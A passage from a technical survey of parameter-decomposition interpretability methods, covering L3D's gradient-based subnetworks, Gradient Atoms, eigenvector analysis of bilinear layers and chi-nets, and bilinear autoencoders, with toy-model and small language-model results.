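where $A$ is $m$ by $r$, $G$ is $r$ by $r$, and $B$ is $n$ by $r$. Its rank is therefore at most $r$. If $m$ and $n$ are 250 and $r$ is 25, this takes 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500. Convolutional networks store some weights in arrays with four dimensions, and the Tucker form covers these too, with one thin matrix per dimension and a small core array that connects them. Chrisman and colleagues also expect real circuits to have lower rank than the whole network, because each one handles fewer features.

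The low-rank form makes it easier to see what a coefficient measures. A matrix's gradient for a single input is $g\,x^\top$, as before, so if a subnetwork's row of $V^{\text{in}}$ has the rank-one share $u\,w^\top$ in that matrix, the matrix adds

$$(u\cdot g)(w\cdot x)$$

to the coefficient. For this to be large, the activation has to point along $w$, and a change in the matrix's output along $u$ has to affect the final output. The encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder responds only to the activation.

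### An example with two weights

Take the network $f(x)=2x_1+3x_2$ with $D=(f-y_r)^2$, so that the gradient is $2\,(f(x)-y_r)\,(x_1,x_2)$. Suppose the only inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their outputs are 2 and 3, and each serves as the reference for the other. For the input $(1,0)$ with reference 3, the gradient is

$$2\,(2-3)\,(1,0)=(-2,0),$$

and for the input $(0,1)$ with reference 2, it is

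$$2\,(3-2)\,(0,1)=(0,2).$$

Two subnetworks, one along $(1,0)$ and one along $(0,1)$, are enough, and each input uses only one of them. The directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ span the same plane, but reconstructing either gradient would take both. If L3D could keep only two of the four coefficients, the error would be 0.71, so training would favour $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

The subnetworks' sizes don't match the weights, though. L3D sets every subnetwork's length to one, and the gradients don't contain enough information to recover the 2 and the 3 anyway. A network with weights of 7 and 8 would produce the same gradients, because its two outputs would still differ by 1. If both weights were 2, the outputs would be equal and both gradients would be zero, even though the network would be using both weights. A wider range of inputs would make the gradients nonzero again. APD and SPD,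 whose parts must add up to the weights, would aim for $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$.

The missing sizes matter when someone wants to switch a circuit off. Intervening with L3D means running the network with the weights $W_0+\delta v$, where $v$ is a subnetwork and $\delta$ is a step size. In this example, a step of −2 along $(1,0)$ removes the first weight, but the decomposition doesn't provide that step size.

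### Four toy models

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on the toy model of superposition, with five features and two hidden dimensions. They configured L3D to find five rank-one subnetworks, and it found one per feature. Each contained both the weights that encode the feature and the weights that decode it, whereas an SPD subcomponent lies within a single matrix. The subnetworks' encoding directions were nearly parallel to those of the original network. Their signs were arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ can reconstruct the same gradients.

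The reconstruction error was 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute it to interference on inputs with several active features. They expect less error in larger networks because those have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. The choice of $k$ may also have contributed. Ten percent of five subnetworks allows an average of only half a subnetwork per input, which is a tight limit even when features are rare.

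Chrisman and colleagues say that each weight in this model matters for only one circuit. That is unlikely to hold in real networks, because it would limit how many circuits could fit. They therefore trained a second model of the same kind on a different task, with ten inputs $X$ and ten outputs $AX$, where $A$ is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. Every input affects every output, so the weights that lead to one output are used for all ten inputs. The circuits share weights and aren't perpendicular in parameter space, which the researchers call circuit superposition.

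L3D found ten subnetworks, each corresponding strongly to a single input, with an error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues also used each subnetwork to estimate the coefficients in $A$ for its input. They took the path with the largest decoding weights and multiplied the encoding and decoding weights along it. The estimates can only be right up to a scale factor, but they correlated closely with the true coefficients ($r^2=0.92$). So the relative sizes of the weights in a subnetwork can still be informative, even though L3D discards the subnetwork's overall length.

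The third model tests circuits of higher rank. It has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group are always active or inactive together, so the expected result is six circuits of rank five. Chrisman and colleagues gave L3D eight subnetworks because training often got stuck in a poor solution without spares. When the subnetworks had rank three, each group got its own subnetwork. The two spares were dead, meaning that they were never in the top $k$ by the end of training.

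Rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so L3D can group inputs correctly without showing what rank a circuit has. Rank one may do nearly as well partly because active inputs take random values between 0 and 1. The five values in an active group are therefore all positive, and the vector they form points roughly along $(1,1,1,1,1)$. If the values are uniform and independent, that direction accounts for 80% of the vector's average squared length.

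The fourth model is the least like a linear map. It has five inputs and four hidden layers of ten neurons with a smooth GeLU nonlinearity, and learns to output the square of each input. With five rank-two subnetworks, L3D again found one per input, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues mostly blame their choice of $k$, which again allowed only half a subnetwork per data point. They say $k$ should probably have been at least 0.2.

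They also tried 3, 5, 10 and 15 rank-one subnetworks on this model. With three, L3D covered only three of the five inputs. With more, the error fell and a few more subnetworks died, but each remaining subnetwork still corresponded to a single input. A researcher who didn't already know there were five functions would have trouble inferring that number from these results.

### Moving along a subnetwork

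If a subnetwork is a circuit, moving the weights along it should mainly change the outputs that depend on that circuit. Chrisman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 inputs to the toy model of superposition. A step along the subnetwork for feature 1 mostly changed the outputs for inputs where feature 1 was active. It had a small effect on inputs whose features overlap with feature 1 in the hidden layer. A large enough step could completely switch off the computation for a feature.

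The squaring model is a harder test because its output depends on the weights in a more complicated way, so a gradient might be misleading far from the current weights. Even so, moving the weights along one subnetwork changed the relevant output a lot and the others only slightly. Very large steps began to disturb the other outputs, but the relevant one still changed far more. When the researchers moved the weights along several subnetworks at once, each output responded mostly to its own subnetwork.

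These tests provide evidence beyond the reconstruction error, which only measures how well L3D fits the gradients it trained on. But both networks are tiny and were trained on data that encouraged a separate circuit for each feature. Chrisman and colleagues caution that switching a computation off is less straightforward in models with more complex loss landscapes.

### A language model and an image classifier

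Chrisman and colleagues then tried L3D on two real networks, with little computing power and hardly any tuning. One was TinyStories-8M, a language model with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They decomposed the attention weights of a middle block into 100 subnetworks, using 10,000 pieces of text, each 16 tokens long. They chose attention because sparse autoencoders have had trouble extracting features from it, and a middle block because they wanted subnetworks that weren't tied too directly to either the current token or the next one.

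To find out what a subnetwork does, Chrisman and colleagues looked for the texts on which it had the most impact, measured as the absolute value of its coefficient, averaged over ten reference outputs. They then listed the next tokens whose scores would change fastest with a small step along the subnetwork. The table gives a few examples, all from their featured favourites except the last, which comes from their full list.

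| Subnetwork | Share of samples where active | Text that ends with | Tokens most affected include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.3% | "Thank" | you |
| 5 | 10.7% | "Once upon" | a, an |
| 71 | 8.0% | "Lily and" | Ben, Tom |
| 21 | 9.4% | "They went to the"; "Tim threw the" | hospital, doctor; ball, balls |
| 99 | 17.2% | "the crumbs on the"; "Once upon a time, there" | floor, table; was, named |

The reconstruction error was 40%, possibly because 100 subnetworks weren't enough. Chrisman and colleagues say that most of the subnetworks correspond to something interpretable, such as a common phrase, a point of grammar or a character from earlier in the sentence. But their evidence for this is qualitative. They describe the featured examples as "cherry-picked" and leave labelling the full list to the reader.

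The full list contains many recognisable patterns, but also a lot of repetition. Three subnetworks have their strongest effects mainly after "From that", where the story usually continues with "day" or "moment". At least four others mainly affect the prediction of "not" after words like "did" and "does". These could be separate circuits that support the same prediction, or L3D may have split one circuit into several. The top examples don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they show where a subnetwork affects the output but not how it produces that effect.

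The image classifier was MobileNetV3-small, a small convolutional network. Chrisman and colleagues again decomposed a middle block into 100 subnetworks, using 10,000 small photographs. The reconstruction error was 23%, lower than the language model's, but 40% of the subnetworks were dead. Some of the others seemed to respond to animal faces, colours, backgrounds or particular objects, but many were harder to interpret than those in the language model. The researchers suspect that these subnetworks pick out shapes that aren't obvious in whole images. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee subnetworks that people can understand. The perturbation tests covered only toy models, so it's also unclear how selective the subnetworks of either real network are.

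### Limits and later work

Some of the problems Chrisman and colleagues list should be easy to fix. They kept $k$ at 0.1 even where they knew more subnetworks had to be active, and they chose the ranks more or less arbitrarily. Better values would probably lower the errors. For the dead subnetworks, they suggest adding a loss term like those that already help sparse autoencoders.

Other problems concern the definition of a circuit. L3D looks for directions that matter on only some inputs and that move an output toward other outputs the network already produces. A network may also contain computations that it uses on every input and that support the more specific circuits, and Chrisman and colleagues aren't sure whether a decomposition should include them. The identity matrix that SPD recovered in the toy model of superposition is a simple example, but none of the four L3D toy models tests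 for anything similar. Chrisman and colleagues also ask whether a circuit is more informative than a feature if people can describe only the circuit's effect on the output.

They suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large models have more weights than they need, which leaves wide regions of parameter space where the loss hardly changes. A future training method might pack circuits more tightly. The circuits could then interfere so much that few would ever be inactive, and L3D's central assumption would fail.

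Chrisman and colleagues propose two extensions. The first is to freeze a model's weights and fine-tune it only along chosen subnetworks, such as those involved in flattery or refusing requests. The second is to replace random references with pairs chosen to differ in one behaviour, so that the gradients isolate that behaviour.

There seems to be no published replication of L3D, and later work on parameter decomposition has mostly followed the ablation methods. Christensen and Smith describe L3D in a few lines before extending SPD to transformers. Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, two of the three people who developed L3D, also helped develop SPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD two months after L3D, they called APD the only method so far for linear parameter decomposition, presumably because L3D's directions don't have to add up to the weights. In their 2026 work on VPD, Bushnaq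 and colleagues call the family that includes APD and SPD "ablation-based", a narrower label that allows methods like L3D to count as parameter decomposition too.

The SPD paper's objections to APD's fixed $k$ and its use of gradients apply in part to L3D. L3D has the same problem with $k$, but it only has to reconstruct gradients, not use them to predict the effect of removing a component. Relying on gradients becomes a risk later, when someone treats L3D's directions as the circuits that the network uses.

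The closest later method is *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which doesn't cite L3D. Rosser fine-tuned the language model Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, training 2.2 million added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Rosser then computed one gradient per training example, rescaled the gradients by curvature so that a few sharply curved directions wouldn't dominate, and decomposed each into a sparse sum of atoms, drawn from a set of 500 directions. The correct response in each training example takes the place of a reference output. As a result, an atom describes how further training on similar examples would change the model, and not necessarily which weights the model already uses.

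To judge each atom, Rosser measured how similar the original gradients were across the 20 examples where it was most active. The average cosine similarity, which Rosser calls coherence, was above 0.5 for only five atoms. These corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and categorization. The clearest atoms generally grouped examples by type of task rather than topic. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures.

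Rosser also moved the added weights along five of the atoms, in both directions and with five step sizes. The table shows how often the model displayed each behaviour on 100 test questions, with the highest and lowest rates these steps produced.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
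| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that the atom controls that behaviour, since damage alone would be unlikely to make the model produce more of them. The decreases are weaker evidence because a large enough change to the weights can stop a model from giving sensible answers at all, and Rosser reports that the model became incoherent after large steps along the yes-or-no atom. An atom's coherence score was also a poor guide to what it could do. The atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest scores of the five but produced by far the largest increase.

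## Bilinear layers: reading a layer's computation from the eigenvectors of its weights

The methods so far explain a finished network by training a second set of parameters, which requires data at every step. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed instead building models from layers that people can analyse exactly. Pearce and colleagues developed this proposal into their eigenvector method, which needs no inputs, further training or sparsity setting.

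### Why ordinary MLP layers are hard to analyse

Before its output matrix, an ordinary MLP layer computes $\sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Sharkey rewrites this as

$$\sigma(Wx)=m(x)\odot(Wx),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With ReLU, $m(x)$ has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. To explain what the layer does with an input, one would have to explain $m(x)$. But in general the only way to obtain $m(x)$ is to run the layer and divide $\sigma(Wx)$ by $Wx$, which is circular.

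A bilinear layer has a second linear map in place of $m(x)$:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

Suppose the input is a sum of features, $x=\sum_i a_id_i$. The output is then

$$g(x)=\sum_i\sum_j a_ia_j\,(Wd_i)\odot(Vd_j),$$

so a person can study the features two at a time and add up the results. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once, and no such sum exists. Pairs can still be numerous, of course. With 100 active features there are 5,050 of them, counting each feature's pairing with itself.

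Sharkey worried that a large network might represent exponentially many features, too many to list. He hoped that researchers could instead learn the rules by which a layer builds its features, much as programmers can understand a program from its code without looking at every possible run. He called this part of the argument speculative and ran no experiments.

### From two weight matrices to a quadratic form

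Write $w_a$ and $v_a$ for row $a$ of $W$ and $V$. Neuron $a$ multiplies two dot products:

$$g(x)_a=(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^\top\big(w_av_a^\top\big)x.$$

Each neuron is therefore a quadratic form whose matrix is an outer product. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that the neuron gives to the product $x_ix_j$. Stacking these matrices for all the neurons produces a third-order tensor, which is an array with three indices instead of two:

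$$B_{aij}=w_{ai}v_{aj}.$$

The first index picks an output, and the other two pick a pair of inputs. Multiplying the layer's output matrix $P$ into the tensor makes the first index run over the layer's actual outputs. With 512 inputs, 2,048 neurons and 512 outputs, the resulting tensor has about 134 million entries, although the three matrices used to compute it have only 3.1 million in total.

Nobody can read 134 million numbers, so Pearce and colleagues look at one direction $u$ in the output at a time. The extent of the output along $u$ is

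$$u\cdot Pg(x)=\sum_a c_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^\top\Big(\sum_a c_a\,w_av_a^\top\Big)x,\qquad c=P^\top u.$$

The matrix in brackets usually isn't symmetric. Any square matrix $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part, $\tfrac12(M+M^\top)$, and an antisymmetric part, $A=\tfrac12(M-M^\top)$. Transposing a number doesn't change it, so $x^\top Ax=x^\top A^\top x=-x^\top Ax$, which is only possible if the value is zero. In other words, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same product, and only their combined weight matters. The symmetric part $Q$ is the interaction matrix for $u$, and its eigenvectors $q_i$ turn the output into a weighted sum of squares:

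$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

The layer computes exactly this quantity. Keeping only the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest $|\lambda_i|$ gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $Q$. If no two eigenvalues are equal, the eigenvectors are also unique apart from their signs, so choosing $u$ determines the rest of the decomposition.

Without an offset, a bilinear layer can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$, and doubling the input always quadruples the output. Adding offsets to both linear maps removes both limitations. The same analysis works if one appends a constant 1 to the input, since multiplying an input by that constant gives a linear term. Pearce and colleagues left offsets out of most of their models because doing so didn't hurt performance.

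### Multiplying two numbers

The smallest interesting case has one neuron that computes $x_1x_2$, with $W=(1\ \ 0)$ and $V=(0\ \ 1)$. The outer product has a single 1 in its top right corner, and its symmetric part is

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$, so

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2.$$

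At $x=(1,1)$, the first projection is $\sqrt2$ and the second is 0, which gives the correct value, $\tfrac12\cdot2-0=1$. At $x=(1,0)$, both projections are $1/\sqrt2$, so the terms $+\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$ cancel.

For inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron is an AND gate. The decomposition expresses it as the difference between a term that responds when either input is on, most strongly when both are, and a term that responds when exactly one is on. The eigenvectors have no cross terms, but their contributions can still cancel. On the input $(1,0)$, for example, they cancel to zero, so removing either eigenvector would change the output. The original description, a product of $x_1$ and $x_2$, is arguably easier to understand. Eigenvectors therefore give a definite set of parts for a layer, but not necessarily the parts a person would pick.

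### When no output direction is available

The method needs a meaningful output direction $u$. In a classifier with one layer, the output weights for each class provide one. Otherwise, Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order SVD, which Sharkey had suggested. They flatten the tensor's two input indices into one, which turns the $d\times d\times d$ array into a $d\times d^2$ matrix, and take the SVD of that matrix. Each singular value comes with an output direction and a vector of length $d^2$. Folding that vector back into a $d\times d$ matrix gives the interaction matrix for that direction, whose eigenvectors are computed as before.

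In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the most important output direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the slant of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues didn't find these directions more interpretable than the digits, but they expect the technique to be more useful for networks with many classes.

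### Digits and clothes

Most of the image experiments use a network with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer. Pearce and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each class, they took the output weights as $u$, computed the eigenvectors, and used the embedding weights to turn the eigenvectors into images.

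Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For digits, the top positive eigenvector usually looked like the whole digit or a characteristic curve. For clothes, it matched particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to its lower part. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but generally matched strokes that would make the image a different digit.

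Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues can determine the network's answer. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network answered correctly because the negative ones lowered the score for 5 the least.

An earlier version of the work, *Weight-based Decomposition* by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), found that a digit classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when it kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, counting positive and negative ones together. Across networks of the same size trained from different random starting points, roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit had a cosine similarity of around 0.9. The top eigenvectors of a network with 30 dimensions had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 to those of a network with 300. Pearce and colleagues later reported 0.8 to 0.9 for the top eigenvector, depending on the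 networks' size.

How readable the eigenvectors are depends on training. Without regularisation, they put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost never on, so the network had probably fitted a few unusual examples. Adding random noise to the training images removed these patterns. In the earlier experiments, adding noise to every layer's input raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training, made the eigenvectors smoother but lowered accuracy. Combining noise and weight decay gave the same accuracy as using neither. Pearce and colleagues conclude that many sets of weights perform equally well, and that regularisation may help training find one that people can interpret.

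The effect of noise on rank is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise leads to fewer important eigenvectors, but measurements in their appendix show that it leads to more. The same measurements show that noise concentrates each eigenvector on fewer pixels, and that weight decay reduces the number of important eigenvectors. Other common techniques helped little. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had no visible effect. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels smeared the edge patterns without removing them, and split some features into several copies at different positions.

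#### A task with a known answer

Eigenvectors that look like digits are weak evidence that the method works, since almost any digit classifier has to use digit-like patterns. A better test comes from a challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. He trained a classifier to answer "true" when an image resembled either a secret target image or its negative, and asked people to work out the rule from the network. The people who solved it needed the training data, a hint and several techniques.

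The eigenvector method doesn't apply to Casper's network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. They took the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as $u$ and found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector showed the target, a handwritten 1. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with more regularisation.

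The result is clear, but the task suits a bilinear layer unusually well. If an eigenvector's entries sum to zero, the projections of an image and its negative onto it have equal size and opposite sign, so their squares are equal. One squared projection can therefore compute nearly the whole rule. The network also needed offsets to learn a good threshold between "true" and "false".

#### Attacking a network through its eigenvectors

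To check that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers, Pearce and colleagues used them to design adversarial masks, which are patterns that cause mistakes when added to an image, without running the network. For each of the top ten positive eigenvectors, they calculated a mask whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. Adding the eigenvector itself would be imprecise, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap.

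A mask for the digit 3 doesn't look like a 3, but adding it to images of other digits made the network misclassify many of them as 3s. Accuracy fell much less when the mask's pixels were shuffled. For a network trained without noise, a mask limited to pixels that are on in less than 1% of images was enough to cause such errors. So the strange patterns at the edges were a real weakness in the network, and it could be found from the weights alone. Shuffled masks are a weak baseline, however, and the experiment doesn't show how the eigenvector masks compare with ones found by searching for the most damaging pattern.

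### Small language models

A single-layer transformer is the simplest language model for testing this idea. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework describes attention-only transformers as sums of separate paths from input to output. Sharkey showed that bilinear layers can be split up this way too, unlike ordinary MLP layers. A bilinear layer multiplies two copies of its input, and each copy is the sum of the current token's embedding and what the attention heads bring from earlier tokens. The product therefore expands into terms that pair the current token with itself, the current token with an earlier one, or two earlier tokens with each other.

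Pearce and colleagues used this to read word patterns from the weights of a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. They looked for pairs of tokens, one earlier and one current, that made a quotation mark more likely to come next. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 strongest pairs were a verb of speaking, such as "shouted", followed by a comma or colon.

To study how the model predicts "swim", Pearce and colleagues subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs from the direction for "swim", because the eigenvectors for "swim" alone mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb. After the subtraction, one eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and one with a negative eigenvalue responded to rain, puddles and baths. But the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue responded both to "love to", which could precede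 any verb, and to putting on clothes, probably because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit". Such mixtures arise easily because the response is squared, which lets one eigenvector respond to two unrelated things that point in opposite directions. Pearce and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in large language models, where any one input contains few of the possible features.

#### Connecting features with weights

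In a deeper model, a middle layer's outputs pass through many other layers before they affect the next token, so the output weights no longer provide useful directions. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of bilinear layers. They then used the weights to calculate how strongly each pair of input features contributes to each output feature:

$$z^{\text{out}}_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{a,b}\tilde b_{cab}\,z^{\text{in}}_a z^{\text{in}}_b\Big).$$

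Here $z$ is a feature's activation, and $\tilde b$ is the layer's tensor written in terms of features instead of individual dimensions. The connections still come from the weights, but this version is no longer independent of inputs because the features come from data.

Their main example comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. One output feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest interactions pair a negation feature with a negative-sentiment feature, and neither has much effect alone. After "not", a context that favours "bad" therefore shifts the prediction toward "good".

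Two eigenvalues of the interaction matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. This is almost the pattern from the $x_1x_2$ example, with $x_1$ as negation and $x_2$ as sentiment. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, while negation and sentiment together mainly activate the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. These two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

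They also ran a broader test on this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. They compared each output feature's activation with an approximation from the top eigenvectors, using only inputs on which the feature was active. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features.

That's a surprisingly good fit for one or two directions out of hundreds, but it depends heavily on the autoencoder. In a separate experiment on the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, even though the autoencoders' reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. A researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that the layer's computations weren't low-rank, despite having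 a nearly as accurate autoencoder. The test also leaves out inputs on which the feature was inactive, where the correlations were generally lower, so it is better evidence about how strongly a feature activates than about whether it activates at all.

### Deployed models aren't bilinear

The obvious objection is that people don't use bilinear models. Many deployed language models do come close. Their MLP layers are gated, which means that they multiply two linear maps but first pass one through a nonlinear function:

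$$P\big((Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx)\big).$$

According to Pearce and colleagues, LLaMA, Mistral and PaLM used SiLU as of 2024, and Gemma used the similar GELU. A layer that uses SiLU in this way is called SwiGLU. With either function as $\sigma$, the output isn't a quadratic form, so the eigenvectors no longer describe it exactly. VPD and L3D don't have this problem because they can decompose an existing network.

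One response is to train bilinear models from the start, if they perform well enough. Sharkey cites a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ordinary ReLU and GELU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Sharkey notes that those models had only about 120 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues ran their own comparison using six-layer models of about 30 million parameters. ReGLU is the gated layer with ReLU as its nonlinear function, and lower losses are better.

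| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's loss. The bilinear layers ran faster, which made up for the difference, though better-optimised code for the other layers might change that. These disadvantages are small, but neither comparison involved training a model with billions of parameters from scratch. Companies that train the largest models might not accept even a 6% loss of data efficiency just to make their models easier to study.

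The other response is to convert existing models. SiLU is the function $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ with $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so the function is linear and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained it on another 280 million. The total is about 0.013% of the 3 trillion tokens of its original training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than for a copy that had the same additional training but kept its SiLU layers, so the converted model gave the correct next token about 5% less probability, on a geometric average. The gap was still shrinking when training ended.

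In the earlier experiments, Pearce and colleagues found that setting $\beta$ straight to 0 worked as well as lowering it gradually. A bilinear TinyLlama reached a loss of 2.354 after 500 million tokens, while an ordinary one levelled off at 2.294 after 105 million.

Conversion seems to take little compute, but it produces a different network. Pearce and colleagues warn that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend using the bilinear version, not just studying it. Eigenvectors from a converted model wouldn't establish how the original works, so a developer who relies on them to check for dangerous behaviour would have to deploy the converted model.

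### More than one layer

With two bilinear layers, the output is a polynomial of degree four. Pearce and colleagues decompose it by working backward. The eigenvectors $q_i$ of the second layer are directions in the first layer's output, so each can serve as the $u$ for a new interaction matrix in the first layer. If that matrix has eigenvalues $\mu_{ij}$ and eigenvectors $r_{ij}$, the output is

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(\sum_j\mu_{ij}\,(r_{ij}\cdot x)^2\Big)^2.$$

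The researchers tried this on a two-layer digit classifier. In the second layer, each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue. For the digit 6, the positive branch added support when it detected sharp lines specific to a 6, while the negative branch responded to vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suspect that this helps the network reject images that only resemble a 6, because such images activate the negative branch more than the positive one.

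The problem is that the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. With 300 dimensions, each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer and 90,000 in the first, and every additional layer multiplies the total by 300. Pearce and colleagues don't expect the procedure to scale to large models without improvements.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this growth by finding one set of directions for each point between layers, instead of a new set for every branch. They call a stack of bilinear layers a χ-net and treat it as a tensor network, a large tensor stored as many small ones joined together. Their algorithm has three steps:

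1. Starting from the input, it rewrites each layer's weights as an orthonormal part and a remainder, and moves the remainder into the next layer. The network's outputs stay the same.
2. Starting from the output, it computes a symmetric matrix at each point between layers that measures how much each direction contributes to the whole network's tensor. The eigenvectors become the new coordinates.
3. It discards the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

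They tested it on a three-layer network with 256 dimensions that classifies photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it only slightly. The table compares the algorithm with an SVD of each layer in isolation by their effective number of dimensions, a measure in which near-zero values count for almost nothing.

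| | Before layer 1 | Before layer 2 | Before layer 3 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of each layer | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| χ-net algorithm | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

A layer can produce output in hundreds of directions even if the rest of the network depends on only a few, and an SVD of that layer can't distinguish those few from the others. Any method that decomposes one weight matrix at a time has the same problem.

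The experiment provides only limited evidence about how the method handles depth. In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction weights, by norm, involve the constant input, so those layers are nearly linear. Dooms and colleagues use this to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they look like typical digits. But it also means that most of the multiplication happens in a single layer, and a χ-net with only one layer already reaches 83.8% accuracy. The method hasn't yet been tested on a network whose layers build complicated features on top of one another, and Dooms and colleagues expect such networks to be harder to interpret.

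They describe χ-nets as being as accurate as their ordinary counterparts, but in their results χ-nets score 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. The guarantee for the third step limits how much the network's tensor can change, but not how much its accuracy can. The algorithm also needs memory proportional to the cube of the layer's width, which is about 17 million numbers at 256 dimensions and about 69 billion at 4,096. The tested network has no attention layers, though the group plans to extend the approach to modern architectures. A theoretical follow-up, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), suggests using tensor networks to automate the search for compact explanations.

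### Quadratic features in ordinary models

The group's latest method works on existing models, but it decomposes their activations rather than their weights. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. For each activation $x$, these autoencoders reconstruct $xx^\top$, the table of all products of two entries of $x$, instead of $x$ itself. Each feature is a quadratic form $x^\top W_ix$, and the eigenvectors of $W_i$ span the small space that the feature responds to. For instance, a feature whose values lie on a circle needs only two eigenvectors.

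Reconstruction was worse when the researchers restricted every feature to a single eigenvector than when they let features combine several. Five dimensions were enough to capture most of these combined features. One feature responds to particular years, and another to references to the United States, with separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.". The researchers interpreted these features by looking at examples and left causal tests to future work.

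Because the features are quadratic, Dooms and colleagues could compare whole autoencoders exactly from their weights. They compared autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual features agreed 15 to 50%, but the spaces the features spanned agreed more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The autoencoders had found nearly the same structure but divided it into different features. Dooms and colleagues suggest that researchers worry less about which division is true and more about which one people can interpret, provided it reconstructs the activations about as well.

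## Singular vectors of the output-value matrix: what an attention head copies

Pearce and colleagues had to train or convert a model before eigenvectors could describe its MLP layers exactly. Attention heads need no conversion in any transformer. For fixed attention weights, what a head adds to the residual stream is a linear function of its inputs, determined by its OV matrix.

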